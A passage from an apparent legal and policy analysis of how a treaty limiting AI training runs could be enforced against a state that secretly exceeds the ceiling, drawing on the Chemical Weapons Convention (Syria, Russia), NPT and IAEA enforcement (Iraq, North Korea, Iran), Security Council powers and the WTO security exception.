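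Ruritania might object that most parties could never have afforded a forbidden run, so its breach hardly changed their position. That argument is weaker, because nuclear-free zones also include countries with no prospect of building a bomb. A deliberate run at more than twice the ceiling would therefore probably allow every party to suspend. The drafters could remove most of the remaining doubt by stating in the treaty that each party accepts the ceiling relying on the others to keep to it.

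That sentence could matter more than it seems to, because Article 42 uses almost the same test to decide who is injured. If Ruritania's breach radically changes the position of all the other parties, each of them is an injured state and can take countermeasures, so the question that Article 54 leaves open no longer matters. But Article 42 applies the test to the particular breach rather than to the treaty as a whole, so a training run that exceeded the ceiling by one per cent might not meet it.

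Suspension is a poor remedy for a breach of this treaty. Under the special rule, a party that suspends the ceiling is free to train large models, even though most of the other parties have done nothing wrong. It could suspend only part of the treaty, such as a promise to share technology, but under this rule that would also affect its obligations to every other party. The procedure is also slow. Article 65 gives the other parties at least three months after written notice to object, except in cases of special urgency.

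### What the Security Council can order

The Security Council can act whether or not the treaty mentions it. Under Article 35 of the UN Charter, any member state can bring a dispute to the Council's attention. The Council's strongest powers are in Chapter VII. If it determines under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, it can order measures short of force under Article 41, including a complete halt to trade, or authorise force under Article 42.

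These powers don't depend on a treaty violation. The Council could treat a training run as a threat to peace even if the state conducting it had never joined the AI treaty, and it could ignore a violation that everyone admitted. Once it orders sanctions, Article 25 obliges all UN members to carry them out, and Article 103 gives that duty priority over their other treaties. States wouldn't need to argue about which state was injured or what a trade agreement allowed.

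The Council can act quickly when its members agree. After Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, it imposed a trade embargo within four days. The United States and European governments had already begun to freeze Iraqi assets with the consent of Kuwait's government. But a Council decision needs nine of fifteen votes, and a single veto can block it, so a treaty that relies on the Council may have no collective response to violations by the states with the largest AI programmes.

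### Trade sanctions and the security exception

Most governments that might punish Ruritania belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its main agreement on goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), makes a selective chip ban unlawful unless an exception applies. Article XI forbids most export bans, and Article I requires members to give one another equal treatment.

The important exception is Article XXI, which allows a member to take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, provided the action falls into one of a few categories. The agreement dates from 1947, so it mentions the materials for nuclear weapons but not computer chips. A government would probably rely on the provisions for goods that supply a military establishment or for an "emergency in international relations". A separate paragraph permits action that members take under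 their UN Charter obligations to maintain peace, including sanctions ordered by the Security Council.

Governments disagree about who decides whether the exception applies. The United States has long argued that each state decides for itself. In 2019, a WTO panel took a narrower view in a dispute over Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit. It accepted that a state has wide discretion over what its security requires, but held that a panel can check whether an emergency exists and that political or economic differences alone do not amount to one. Russia still won because its relations with Ukraine had deteriorated so badly. In 2022, another panel rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had lacked enough members to hear cases since 2019, so the ruling was left without legal effect.

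A chip ban after a forbidden training run would have a reasonable chance of qualifying for the exception. The chips are the means of committing the violation, and a secret run could cause the kind of crisis that the 2019 panel had in mind. A ban on all trade would be harder to connect to security. Ruritania could also argue that its rivals were treating commercial competition as an emergency. China made a similar complaint in December 2022, when it challenged American chip controls at the WTO and called them protectionist.

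The security exception in GATT Article XXI covers less than governments sometimes need. When Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, members of the European Community banned Argentine imports, and GATT members disputed whether Article XXI justified the ban. The Community also suspended its agreements with Argentina on textiles and on mutton and lamb, to which the GATT's security exceptions did not apply. It is also unsettled whether a WTO member can defend a trade restriction as a countermeasure against a violation of another treaty.

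### Three states against Ruritania

Suppose three parties to an AI treaty learn that Ruritania has finished its secret training run. One is Ruritania's main rival, which has large laboratories. Another makes advanced chips. The third is a financial centre with no AI industry, whose banks hold money for both the Ruritanian company and Ruritania's central bank. All four states belong to the WTO. The treaty limits training and provides for inspections but has no enforcement clause.

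The three states can condemn Ruritania, recall their ambassadors and end voluntary cooperation the same day. They can also demand that it stop any further training and delete the model.

The chipmaker can probably stop its exports as well. It would invoke Article XXI and, as a fallback, call the ban a countermeasure. It should demand compliance first and say that sales will resume when Ruritania complies. The ban would be harder to defend if the chipmaker kept supplying another country that had done the same thing, because the security justification would then look like an excuse.

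The asset freeze is more doubtful. If an investment treaty protects the company, it may be able to sue the financial centre in its own name, as the American corn syrup producers sued Mexico. International law also generally protects the central bank's reserves from foreign courts, and lawyers disagree about whether a freeze by government order violates that protection. If it does, the financial centre needs the countermeasures defence, so it has to show that it is an injured state. It has no laboratories, so it would struggle to show that the breach specially affected it, and would have to argue that a breach of the ceiling changes every party's position.

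An enforcement clause could make these steps lawful. By ratifying the treaty, Ruritania would agree in advance that the other parties may stop selling it chips or freeze specified assets. It could also accept penalties of a fixed length, which the rules on countermeasures don't allow. The clause might not fully protect the other parties in a trade case, because a WTO panel could decline to apply the AI treaty. They could address this by obtaining a WTO waiver, as governments did in 2003 for restrictions on trade in conflict diamonds.

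A clause could also provide for an agreed finding. Without such a finding, the chipmaker and the financial centre might have to act on intelligence that the rival refuses to show them, and they would bear the legal risk if it proved wrong. They could rely more safely on a treaty body's decision if Ruritania had agreed in advance to be bound by it. Such a decision would also have helped Mexico before its second tribunal.

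The general rules would allow the three to respond, but they wouldn't oblige anyone else to join in. A fourth party could sell Ruritania the chips that the chipmaker withheld, unless the AI treaty or another rule forbade the sale. Unless the Security Council imposed a duty to stop such sales, the parties would need a clause with the word "shall" to create one. Such a duty matters most for chips and other goods that a few countries supply, because one seller that doesn't join can undo much of the effect.

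A badly drafted enforcement clause could leave the parties with fewer options than no clause at all. If it listed only a chip ban, Ruritania could argue under Article 55 that the treaty had excluded asset freezes. A sentence preserving the parties' other rights under international law would counter that argument. A requirement to get permission before retaliating would be harder to work around. For example, WTO members have agreed not to retaliate against one another's trade violations without authorisation. If an AI treaty imposed the same condition and its council decided by consensus, one member could block a response that the chipmaker might otherwise have lawfully made alone.

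## How does the Chemical Weapons Convention deal with violations?

No single government can block a response under the Chemical Weapons Convention, because its political bodies can act by a two-thirds vote. The Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 parties. It bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and requires states that have them to destroy them. Article XII is its enforcement clause, and the MIRI draft borrows from it.

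The parties run the Convention through the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Every party belongs to its Conference of the States Parties, which normally meets once a year. The Conference elects a 41-member Executive Council, which oversees compliance between sessions. A Technical Secretariat, headed by a Director-General, inspects sites and reports the facts to both bodies.

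### The four paragraphs of Article XII

The first paragraph of Article XII, *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions*, obliges the Conference to take "the necessary measures" to ensure compliance and remedy any breach. This duty is weaker than it sounds because the Conference has to carry it out through the next three paragraphs, two of which leave the decision to its discretion.

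Under paragraph 2, the Council first asks the state to correct the problem by a set date. If the state fails to do so, the Conference may, on the Council's recommendation, restrict or suspend the state's rights and privileges under the Convention until it takes the necessary action. This penalty is limited to rights and privileges that the Convention itself grants. The words "inter alia" leave room for other measures, but *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014) argues that they would have to resemble a loss of rights.

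Under paragraph 3, the Conference may recommend collective measures when prohibited activities could do "serious damage to the object and purpose" of the Convention, but no party has to follow the recommendation. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, notes that these measures cannot include force. Trapp, a chemist, advised negotiators of the Convention and later spent 13 years at the OPCW. The measures must also conform with international law, so a state that breaks a trade agreement by following a recommendation might still need to justify the breach under the security exception or the law on countermeasures.

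Under paragraph 4, the Conference must bring cases of particular gravity to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. However, the Conference decides which cases are grave enough, and neither UN body has to act on them.

| Step | What triggers it | Who decides | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to correct a problem (Article VIII) | Concern about compliance | Council, by two-thirds of all members (28 of 41) | Sets a deadline; missing it opens the way to suspension |
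| Suspension of rights (XII.2) | An unmet request | Conference, by two-thirds of votes cast | Binding on the violator |
| Collective measures (XII.3) | Serious damage to the treaty's purpose | Conference, by two-thirds of votes cast | Recommendation only |
| Referral to the UN (XII.4) | Particular gravity | Conference, by two-thirds of votes cast; the Council can also refer grave cases | The UN may ignore it |

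The Conference must first try to reach consensus and may vote only after a cooling-off period. Abstentions don't count in the Conference, but in the Council they have the same effect as votes against.

Article XII doesn't mention a formal finding of non-compliance. Trapp describes the Convention as vague on who decides whether a state has broken it. Some negotiators wanted each party to judge for itself, while others expected the Council to decide. Trapp infers from the voting rules that the Council has this power.

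### The missed deadlines

Russia and the United States, which had the largest stockpiles, were the first countries to put serious strain on the system. Russia had declared about 40,000 tons of chemical weapons and the United States about 28,000. The Convention required its original parties to destroy their chemical weapons by 29 April 2007 and allowed extensions of up to five years. According to the OPCW, by the end of 2011 Russia had destroyed 60 per cent of its most dangerous category of weapons and the United States 90 per cent. Libya, which had a much smaller stockpile, had destroyed 54 per cent before a breakdown at its disposal plant and a civil war stopped the work.

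All three announced that they would miss the 2012 deadline. The United States had already warned in its 2006 request for the extension that it didn't expect to finish in time.

According to Trapp, the parties briefly discussed using Article XII but rejected it as unwise and counterproductive. They could have amended the Convention to move the deadline, but that would have made the delay look normal. Instead, after more than a year of negotiation, the Conference used its general powers to adopt the OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011).

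This decision required the three states to continue the destruction at their own expense and set dates for completing it. They also had to report regularly and let Council members visit their destruction sites. The Conference would review their progress. The decision set no penalty and, as the Arms Control Association reported, attributed the delay to reasons "unrelated to the commitment" of the three states. The decision uses the word "compliance" only twice, both in the preamble.

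Iran objected and wanted the Conference to recognise the delay as non-compliance, report it to the United Nations and set a short time limit. Iran had a good legal case, because the Convention allowed no extension beyond 2012. But the softer approach did get the weapons destroyed. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, more than eleven years after the deadline. Taking away the American vote would not have sped up the construction of destruction plants, and it might have made Congress less willing to pay for them.

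The parties may have been lenient with Russia and the United States partly because both states were powerful, but Libya received the same terms. Albania missed its 2007 deadline by a few months, reportedly because its incinerator had burned out. It had not requested an extension, yet it faced no Article XII measures either.

Environmental treaties such as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer use similar procedures, which aim to bring a state back into compliance without accusing it of wrongdoing. These procedures suit a state that admits the problem and wants to fix it. An AI agreement could use them for a party that was late in moving its chips to monitored facilities. They would do little about Ruritania's secret site, because Ruritania would first have to admit that the site existed.

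### Syria: from accession to suspension

Syria joined the Convention under threat of attack. In August 2013, sarin, a nerve agent, killed many people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and Western governments threatened military strikes. The United States and Russia then agreed on a plan to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons, which the Security Council endorsed. Syria became a party on 14 October. A joint mission of the OPCW and the United Nations eliminated the declared stockpile in about a year.

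The declaration was incomplete. President Bashar al-Assad's government had listed 26 sites, but the OPCW came to suspect about 100 more, according to the Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). By 2014 there were also new reports of attacks with toxic chemicals.

The parties already had strong tools for investigating these suspicions. Any party could request a challenge inspection. In 2013 the Council had also told the Secretariat to inspect any site that a party linked to the Syrian programme, and the Council could not stop such an inspection. By 2019 no party had used either procedure. Trapp suggests that governments feared the political risk, and a failed investigation could have discredited the procedures.

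The Director-General instead set up two teams with Syria's consent, one to establish whether attacks had taken place and the other to check Syria's declaration. This got inspectors into the country, but the parties had never negotiated rules for such teams, which made it easier for Syria and Russia to dispute the findings.

Neither team had the task of identifying the attackers. In 2015, the Security Council gave that task to a separate body, the Joint Investigative Mechanism, which attributed three attacks in 2014 and 2015 to Syrian forces. In October 2017, it also held Syria responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun that April. Russia vetoed the renewal of the mechanism's mandate, which ended in November. That month, the OPCW's Council failed to agree on either of two draft decisions, one that blamed Syria and another, from Russia and Iran, that questioned the investigation.

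The Conference broke the deadlock in June 2018, when a special session voted 82 to 24 to have the Secretariat identify those behind chemical attacks in Syria. Britain had campaigned for the session after attackers in the English city of Salisbury used Novichok, a nerve agent, against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter that March. Some members regarded the decision as a disguised amendment to the Convention.

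The Secretariat's new Investigation and Identification Team published its first report in April 2020. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had attacked the town of Ltamenah three times in March 2017. Aircraft dropped sarin on the 24th and the 30th, and a helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder through a hospital roof on the 25th. The three attacks affected at least 106 people, according to the figures in the OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021).

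On 9 July 2020 the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks, declare any weapons it still had, and resolve the open questions about its original declaration. The Council also decided in advance to recommend action under Article XII if the Director-General reported that Syria had failed to do so. This denied Syria's allies a second chance to block the case in the Council.

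The Director-General reported in October that Syria had done none of the three. On 21 April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote in the Conference and the Council, to stand for election to the Council, and to hold office in any OPCW body. The Arms Control Association's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* reported a vote of 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions. Russia and China voted against. If abstentions had counted, the decision would have fallen four votes short of a two-thirds majority.

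Syria kept its seat and all its obligations. *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* (Abdulghany, 2026) points out that Syria could still attend meetings and submit documents. Abdulghany heads the Syrian Network for Human Rights, which documents abuses in the war.

### Collective measures and the way back

By November 2023, Syria had still not completed any of the three tasks. The Conference then applied paragraph 3 for the first time. In the OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2023), it decided that Syria had seriously damaged the Convention's purpose and recommended that the parties:

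- stop supplying Syria with certain chemical ingredients and with equipment that could make weapons as well as civilian products;
- consider further limits on transfers that could help its weapons programme;
- assist criminal investigations into the attacks.

In the same decision, the Conference used paragraph 4 to send the case to the General Assembly and the Security Council, where Russia still had its veto.

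Newsday reported 69 votes in favour, 10 against and 45 abstentions. Support may have fallen since 2021 because a trade restriction requires more of the other parties than a suspension of voting rights does. Another possible reason is that the Arab League had readmitted Assad's government that May and some states were repairing relations with it. The measures were mild in any case, since each party was to apply them in accordance with its own laws and some governments already controlled exports of this kind.

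Under the 2021 decision, the Conference would restore Syria's rights once the Director-General reported that Syria had completed all three tasks. Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government opened sites and archives to inspectors. It couldn't quickly answer every question about a secret programme that others had run, so it had no prospect of meeting the condition soon.

The parties changed the condition for restoring Syria's rights. In the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), the Conference let the Council restore them "taking into account any progress made", and added that the decision set no precedent. The Council restored them by consensus on 9 July 2026. Abdulghany writes that 19 of the 26 issues the Secretariat had raised were still unresolved ten days earlier.

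A strict condition made sense for Assad, who could have met it at any time by telling the truth. The same condition would have punished his successors' government even though it was cooperating. The MIRI draft sets no condition for ending sanctions, which is the opposite defect. A treaty could avoid both problems by naming the tasks a violator must complete and allowing a vote to restore some rights before all of them are done.

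Syria's return also shows how long the consequences of concealment can last. In May 2026, inspectors announced that they had found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets left over from Assad's rule. Syria destroyed 42 munitions in August, the first such destruction since 2014. In November, its delegation was still seeking an end to "exceptional measures", according to Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting* (2026). Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security* (2026) reports that the Director-General warned in October that unpaid dues, particularly from the United States, could force the OPCW to cut back its missions to Syria.

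### What did Article XII achieve in Syria?

Article XII gave governments a lawful way to act together after Russia had blocked action in the Security Council. They didn't have to settle who counted as an injured state or whether uninjured states could take countermeasures. Syria had accepted the possibility of suspension when it joined, and the Conference acted on evidence from its own investigators rather than from a rival's intelligence service. A judgment by 87 governments is also harder to dismiss as propaganda than a statement by the United States or Britain.

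The procedure may also have helped after Assad's fall. The new government had the three tasks from 2020 to work through and suspended rights to win back. Syrian officials evidently valued those rights, since they thanked the Netherlands in November 2026 for helping to restore them. But they had bigger reasons to cooperate. The day before the Council's decision, the United States had announced that it would take Syria off its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

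Article XII achieved very little while Assad ruled. The OPCW suspended Syria's vote, one of 193, four years after the Ltamenah attacks. i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls the suspension "largely symbolic". Two and a half years later, Syria had met none of the demands, and the hidden sites were opened only after the rebels won.

The clause itself caused only part of the delay. Investigators attributed the attacks three years after they happened, and the Council made its request three months later. The Conference suspended Syria just over nine months after that, but the pandemic caused some of this delay. According to The Trench, a disarmament blog, the Conference split its session in two and used the first sitting, which began on 30 November 2020, mainly to pass a budget. In a normal year, it might have suspended Syria within five months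 of the request.

That would still be far too slow for a forbidden training run. The 90-day deadline alone is almost four times as long as Ruritania's 23-day run. An AI treaty could shorten the deadline and specify in advance who identifies the violator, which would remove much of the delay seen in Syria.

The small penalty is a more serious weakness, and faster voting wouldn't fix it. Paragraph 2 only lets members take away benefits that the treaty provides, and a vote at the OPCW matters little to a government that uses nerve gas to survive a civil war. If a treaty gave its members access to AI chips, suspending that access would be a heavier penalty. But the other members would lose sales, so they might be slower to impose it than the OPCW's members were to take away Syria's vote.

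### Russia

The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* (2026) accuses Russia of several violations. Britain blames Russia for the Novichok in Salisbury, which killed a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, and for poisoning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with Novichok in 2020. It considers a second poisoning of Navalny by Russia in 2024, with the lethal toxin epibatidine, "highly likely". It also accuses Russian forces of systematically using riot control agents, such as tear gas, in Ukraine. Police may use these agents, but the Convention forbids them as a method of warfare. Russia denies the accusations.

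As of early December 2026, there is no known decision against Russia under Article XII. One procedural reason is that the Conference has no clear basis for suspending Russia's rights unless Russia misses a deadline set by the Council, and the Council hasn't set one. After the Salisbury attack, Britain conducted a criminal investigation, asked the OPCW to confirm which agent the attackers had used, and demanded an explanation from Moscow. Trapp notes that Britain alluded to an undeclared Russian weapons programme but never formally raised it at the OPCW as a matter of non-compliance.

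The evidence on Ukraine is also incomplete. The 2018 decision instructed the Secretariat to identify attackers in Syria, but elsewhere it can only provide expertise to a party that asks for help with its own investigation. In November 2026, Ukraine published a national report in which it held Russia responsible. In its *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* that month, Britain said the Secretariat had confirmed that the report's methods were sound, and called for the OPCW to identify those responsible independently as the "necessary next step".

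The 2023 decision on Syria would give such a finding at least one practical consequence. If the OPCW identifies any other party as responsible for a chemical attack, the Director-General must report what is known about transfers of listed chemicals to that state. Exporters would then have to consider that their sales to Russia might become public.

The parties have also shown their disapproval through elections to the Executive Council. Russia lost its seat in 2023, when it received 65 votes and needed 66, and it failed again in 2024 and 2025. In November 2026 it received 46 votes, while Poland got 117 and Estonia 111, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote*. Russia complained that others had kept members from choosing freely. Exclusion from the Council was also part of Syria's punishment, but Russia's exclusion required no investigation,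 request or use of Article XII. Russia can still vote in the Conference and run for the Council again.

A formal suspension would be harder. If all 46 states that voted for Russia's candidacy voted against suspension, its supporters would need 92 votes, more than either Syrian decision received. Some of those 46 would probably abstain instead, so the election is only a rough guide to the vote.

The other paragraphs provide weaker options against Russia. Many of the governments most likely to follow a recommendation for collective measures have already sanctioned Russia over the war, and those that still trade with it could ignore the recommendation. Russia would veto any Security Council action that followed a referral under paragraph 4.

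## How is the Non-Proliferation Treaty enforced without a sanctions clause?

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), referral to the UN Security Council is the main way to organise a collective response to a violation. The treaty took effect in 1970, and nearly every state has joined it. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections of their civilian nuclear work. In return, they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate on disarmament.

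The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published in full by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), has eleven articles. None sets a penalty or gives any body the power to decide that a party has broken the treaty. The closest thing to a sanction is a trade condition in Article III, which bars parties from supplying nuclear material or specialised equipment to a state without nuclear weapons unless inspections will cover it. The condition applies without a vote, but it doesn't stop sales to a state that has cheated elsewhere. Russia began loading fuel into Iran's power reactor at Bushehr in 2010, when Iran was under UN sanctions over its nuclear programme.

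### From the inspectors to the Security Council

Enforcement depends on a separate legal text, the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The NPT requires each party without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Safeguards are the records, seals, cameras and visits inspectors use to check that nuclear material stays in civilian use.

Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute sets out the procedure for violations. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Agency's 35-member Board of Governors. If the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to correct it "forthwith" and must report the case to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board makes these decisions by a simple majority of those voting, and no member has a veto.

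The Agency can impose some penalties itself. If the state doesn't correct the problem within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off nuclear assistance and call for the return of materials and equipment. The General Conference, in which all members sit, may suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds vote on the Board's recommendation.

These penalties are weak today because few states depend on the IAEA for anything they badly need. The threat to take back nuclear material would have mattered if the IAEA had become a major supplier, as governments expected when they agreed the Statute in 1956.

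The main safeguards offence is diversion, the use of nuclear material for weapons. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, says the negotiators of the model safeguards agreement doubted that inspectors could ever prove it. Paragraph 19 of that agreement therefore lets the IAEA's Board of Governors report a state if the Agency can't verify that no diversion has occurred. The Board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. Carlson, a former head of Australia's safeguards office, adds that the Board needs enough evidence to consider diversion more likely than not. But he thinks that blocking inspectors is enough on its own to justify a finding.

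A similar rule would let an AI treaty body act against Ruritania if it refused to show inspectors the records of its secret site.

### Iraq: sanctions before the finding

Iraq, a member of the NPT since 1969, let inspectors visit its declared facilities during the 1980s while secretly working on enriching uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that can fuel a bomb. The IAEA discovered the extent of this work only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

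In April 1991, the Security Council adopted Resolution 687. It ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and gave inspectors much wider access than Iraq's safeguards agreement did. It also tied the trade embargo, which the Council had imposed after the invasion of Kuwait, to Iraq's disarmament. The IAEA's Board found Iraq in non-compliance on 18 July, more than eleven months after the embargo began.

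The inspectors' authority came from Security Council resolutions and Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, so the case is little evidence of what the NPT can do by itself. The inspections did work, despite Iraqi obstruction. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment. By early 1994 the IAEA had removed Iraq's known stock of highly enriched uranium, and by 1998 it saw no sign that Iraq could still produce its own.

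The embargo lasted until May 2003, after the American-led invasion. The Council had to agree that Iraq had disarmed before it could lift the embargo, and a permanent member can use its veto to prolong sanctions as well as to prevent them. American officials had suggested that they would keep the embargo in place as long as Saddam Hussein ruled. This gave Iraq less reason to cooperate, and it stopped cooperating in 1998. Investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion found no revived nuclear programme.

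### North Korea: thirteen years and a way out

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in 1992. It told inspectors that it had separated plutonium only once, in a small amount. Their samples indicated that it had done so several times, and satellite images pointed to two undeclared waste sites. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect both. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

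The Board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April and reported it to the Security Council. In May, the Council only asked North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal from the treaty, and China still abstained. North Korea suspended the withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect.

A year later, North Korea removed the fuel from its reactor in a way that made it impossible to determine how much plutonium the reactor had produced. The Board used its own penalty and suspended all technical assistance except for medical projects. North Korea left the IAEA three days later. The United States began to seek UN sanctions, which North Korea said it would treat as an act of war.

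Former president Jimmy Carter then flew to Pyongyang, and the crisis ended with the Agreed Framework of October 1994. North Korea froze its plutonium production under IAEA monitoring in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted eight years and probably delayed the bomb more than anything the Security Council did during that time, but the deal rewarded North Korea for returning to part of what it had already promised.

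The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment and stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, saying it had already served all but one day of its notice period in 1993. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council again in February, but the Council took no action. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006. Five days later, the Council adopted Resolution 1718, which banned trade in major weapons, luxuries, and nuclear and missile goods, and ordered governments to freeze the assets of people and companies linked to the programme.

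When North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, more than thirteen years had passed since the IAEA Board found it in non-compliance. It has tested five more weapons since then, and much harsher sanctions have not persuaded it to disarm.

Article X of the NPT made North Korea's withdrawal easy. A party may leave on three months' notice on the same condition as in the MIRI draft, that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Nielsen and Simpson (2004) point out that the drafters took this wording from the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The drafters added that the state must also notify the Security Council and describe the events. The Council therefore gets a warning and an explanation, but Article X gives it no power to refuse. North Korea's way of counting the three months reduced the warning to a day. The other parties have never formally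 decided whether the withdrawal was valid, partly because accepting it would set an example for other states, while rejecting it would mean that a current party has nuclear weapons without being a recognised nuclear-weapon state under the treaty.

Goldschmidt (2009), in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, supports a general Security Council resolution under Chapter VII to deal with such withdrawals in advance. If a state gave notice of withdrawal after being found non-compliant, the notice would count as a threat to peace, and the state would have to surrender everything it had received under safeguards. Goldschmidt, who once headed the IAEA's safeguards department, also wants a second resolution requiring any state that fails to cooperate after such a finding to suspend its enrichment and plutonium work. The equivalent suspension for Ruritania would be a halt to all its large training runs,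 including the lawful ones, until it had explained the secret site.

His approach has a big advantage over the usual practice because the permanent members would agree on a rule before they knew which ally it would affect. They have adopted only part of it. In Resolution 1887, passed in 2009, the Council promised to address any withdrawal "without delay" and affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving. It also encouraged exporters to reserve the right to take back what they had sold. The MIRI draft's duty to give up chips before leaving follows the same logic but is part of the treaty itself, so it would bind a party without a Council vote.

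### Iran: fifteen months to the first sanctions

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed two secret nuclear sites. The Director General reported in November 2003 that Iran had concealed many nuclear activities and broken its safeguards agreement. By then, the foreign ministers of Britain, France and Germany had negotiated a deal to avoid referral. Iran agreed to suspend enrichment and sign the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors broader access. According to Goldschmidt, this deal was the main reason the Board did not refer Iran then.

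Iran observed the suspension only intermittently. The following summer it gave notice that it would resume some of the work. It accepted a new suspension that November but broke it in August 2005. On 24 September the Board found Iran in non-compliance but did not set a date for reporting this to the Security Council. In February 2006 it voted to send the report. Iran responded by ending its voluntary application of the Additional Protocol, so inspectors lost the access it provided as pressure on Iran increased.

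The Council demanded in July 2006 that Iran suspend enrichment. It imposed the first sanctions in Resolution 1737 on 23 December, fifteen months after the finding. The resolution banned trade in sensitive nuclear and missile items and froze some assets, but Russia secured an exemption for reactors like the one it was building at Bushehr.

Iran continued to enrich uranium while it answered some of the IAEA's questions. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019) describes an August 2007 work plan that settled most of them but left open whether Iran had done research on weapons. By 2013 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, up from a few hundred in 2006. The Security Council tightened its sanctions, and the United States and the European Union added much more damaging ones on oil and banking. In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its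 programme in return for relief. The sanctions helped bring about the deal, but by then Iran had a far larger programme to bargain with.

### When did the Council act?

By 2022, according to Carlson, the Board had reported six states for non-compliance.

| State | Board's finding | First UN sanctions connected to the nuclear programme | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | July 1991 | Embargo of August 1990, tied to disarmament in April 1991 | Sanctions came first |
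| Romania | 1992 | None; its new government had disclosed its predecessor's work | – |
| North Korea | April 1993 | October 2006 | 13 years and 6 months |
| Libya | March 2004 | None; it had given up its weapons programme | – |
| Iran | September 2005 | December 2006 | 15 months |
| Syria | June 2011 | None | – |

The missing clause mattered most in the case of Syria. The Board found that a building in the desert, which Israel had bombed in 2007, was very likely an undeclared reactor. Russia and China voted against the finding. The Security Council received a formal report but never adopted a resolution on it, and the report had no visible effect.

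The sanctions on North Korea and Iran were nevertheless stronger than anything the OPCW could impose, because every UN member had to apply them. A treaty can therefore lead to severe and binding sanctions without naming any. But sanctions reached this way aren't predictable, since those on North Korea and Iran depended on Russia and China being willing to join the Western members of the Security Council.

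China became willing to sanction North Korea because of a nuclear test. The Security Council had done almost nothing about years of inspectors' evidence, but it imposed sanctions five days after an explosion that seismographs around the world could register. A forbidden training run produces no such signal. Governments might respond as quickly to a catastrophe caused by a model, but by then an AI treaty would have failed at its main purpose.

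The veto is also less of an obstacle to the NPT than it would be to an AI treaty. The five nuclear-weapon states are the Security Council's permanent members, and the treaty's ban on acquiring weapons doesn't apply to them. A permanent member may veto sanctions to protect an ally, but it never has to vote on sanctions against itself for having nuclear weapons. A limit on training runs would also bind the United States and China, which could veto sanctions against themselves. Referral to the Council could still work against another state if no permanent member wanted to protect it.

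### The violations that the Board didn't report

In 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had conducted undeclared experiments, separating a little plutonium in the early 1980s and using lasers to enrich a tiny amount of uranium in 2000. Some of that uranium was enriched close to the level needed for a weapon. A few months later, the IAEA's Board heard that Egypt had failed to declare 67 kilograms of a uranium compound, some fuel rods, and experiments that continued until 2003.

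In both cases, the Director General called the failures a matter of concern, and the Board issued only a chair's summary encouraging further cooperation. The Statute requires the Board to report any non-compliance it finds, but the Board can avoid this duty by making no finding.

The Board had decent reasons for restraint. South Korea had come forward itself, its government said it hadn't known about the experiments, and the amounts were small. Carlson attributes both countries' failures largely to poor training and regulators who lacked independence. But politics also mattered, and reporting South Korea before Iran would have looked absurd. Goldschmidt notes that the Board had not yet made a finding against Iran, whose violations were much worse, and that South Korea was taking part in talks on North Korea's programme.

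The result in South Korea was good despite the leniency. The government cooperated fully, and the IAEA was later able to conclude that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use. The result in Egypt was less satisfactory, because the Agency dropped the subject from its later annual reports without saying that the matter was resolved. Iran could point to the difference in treatment. It also argued that its referral had no legal basis because the inspectors had never used the word "non-compliance". Goldschmidt rejects this argument because the word was missing from the report on Libya too, but he thinks the Board's inconsistency gave Iran an opening.

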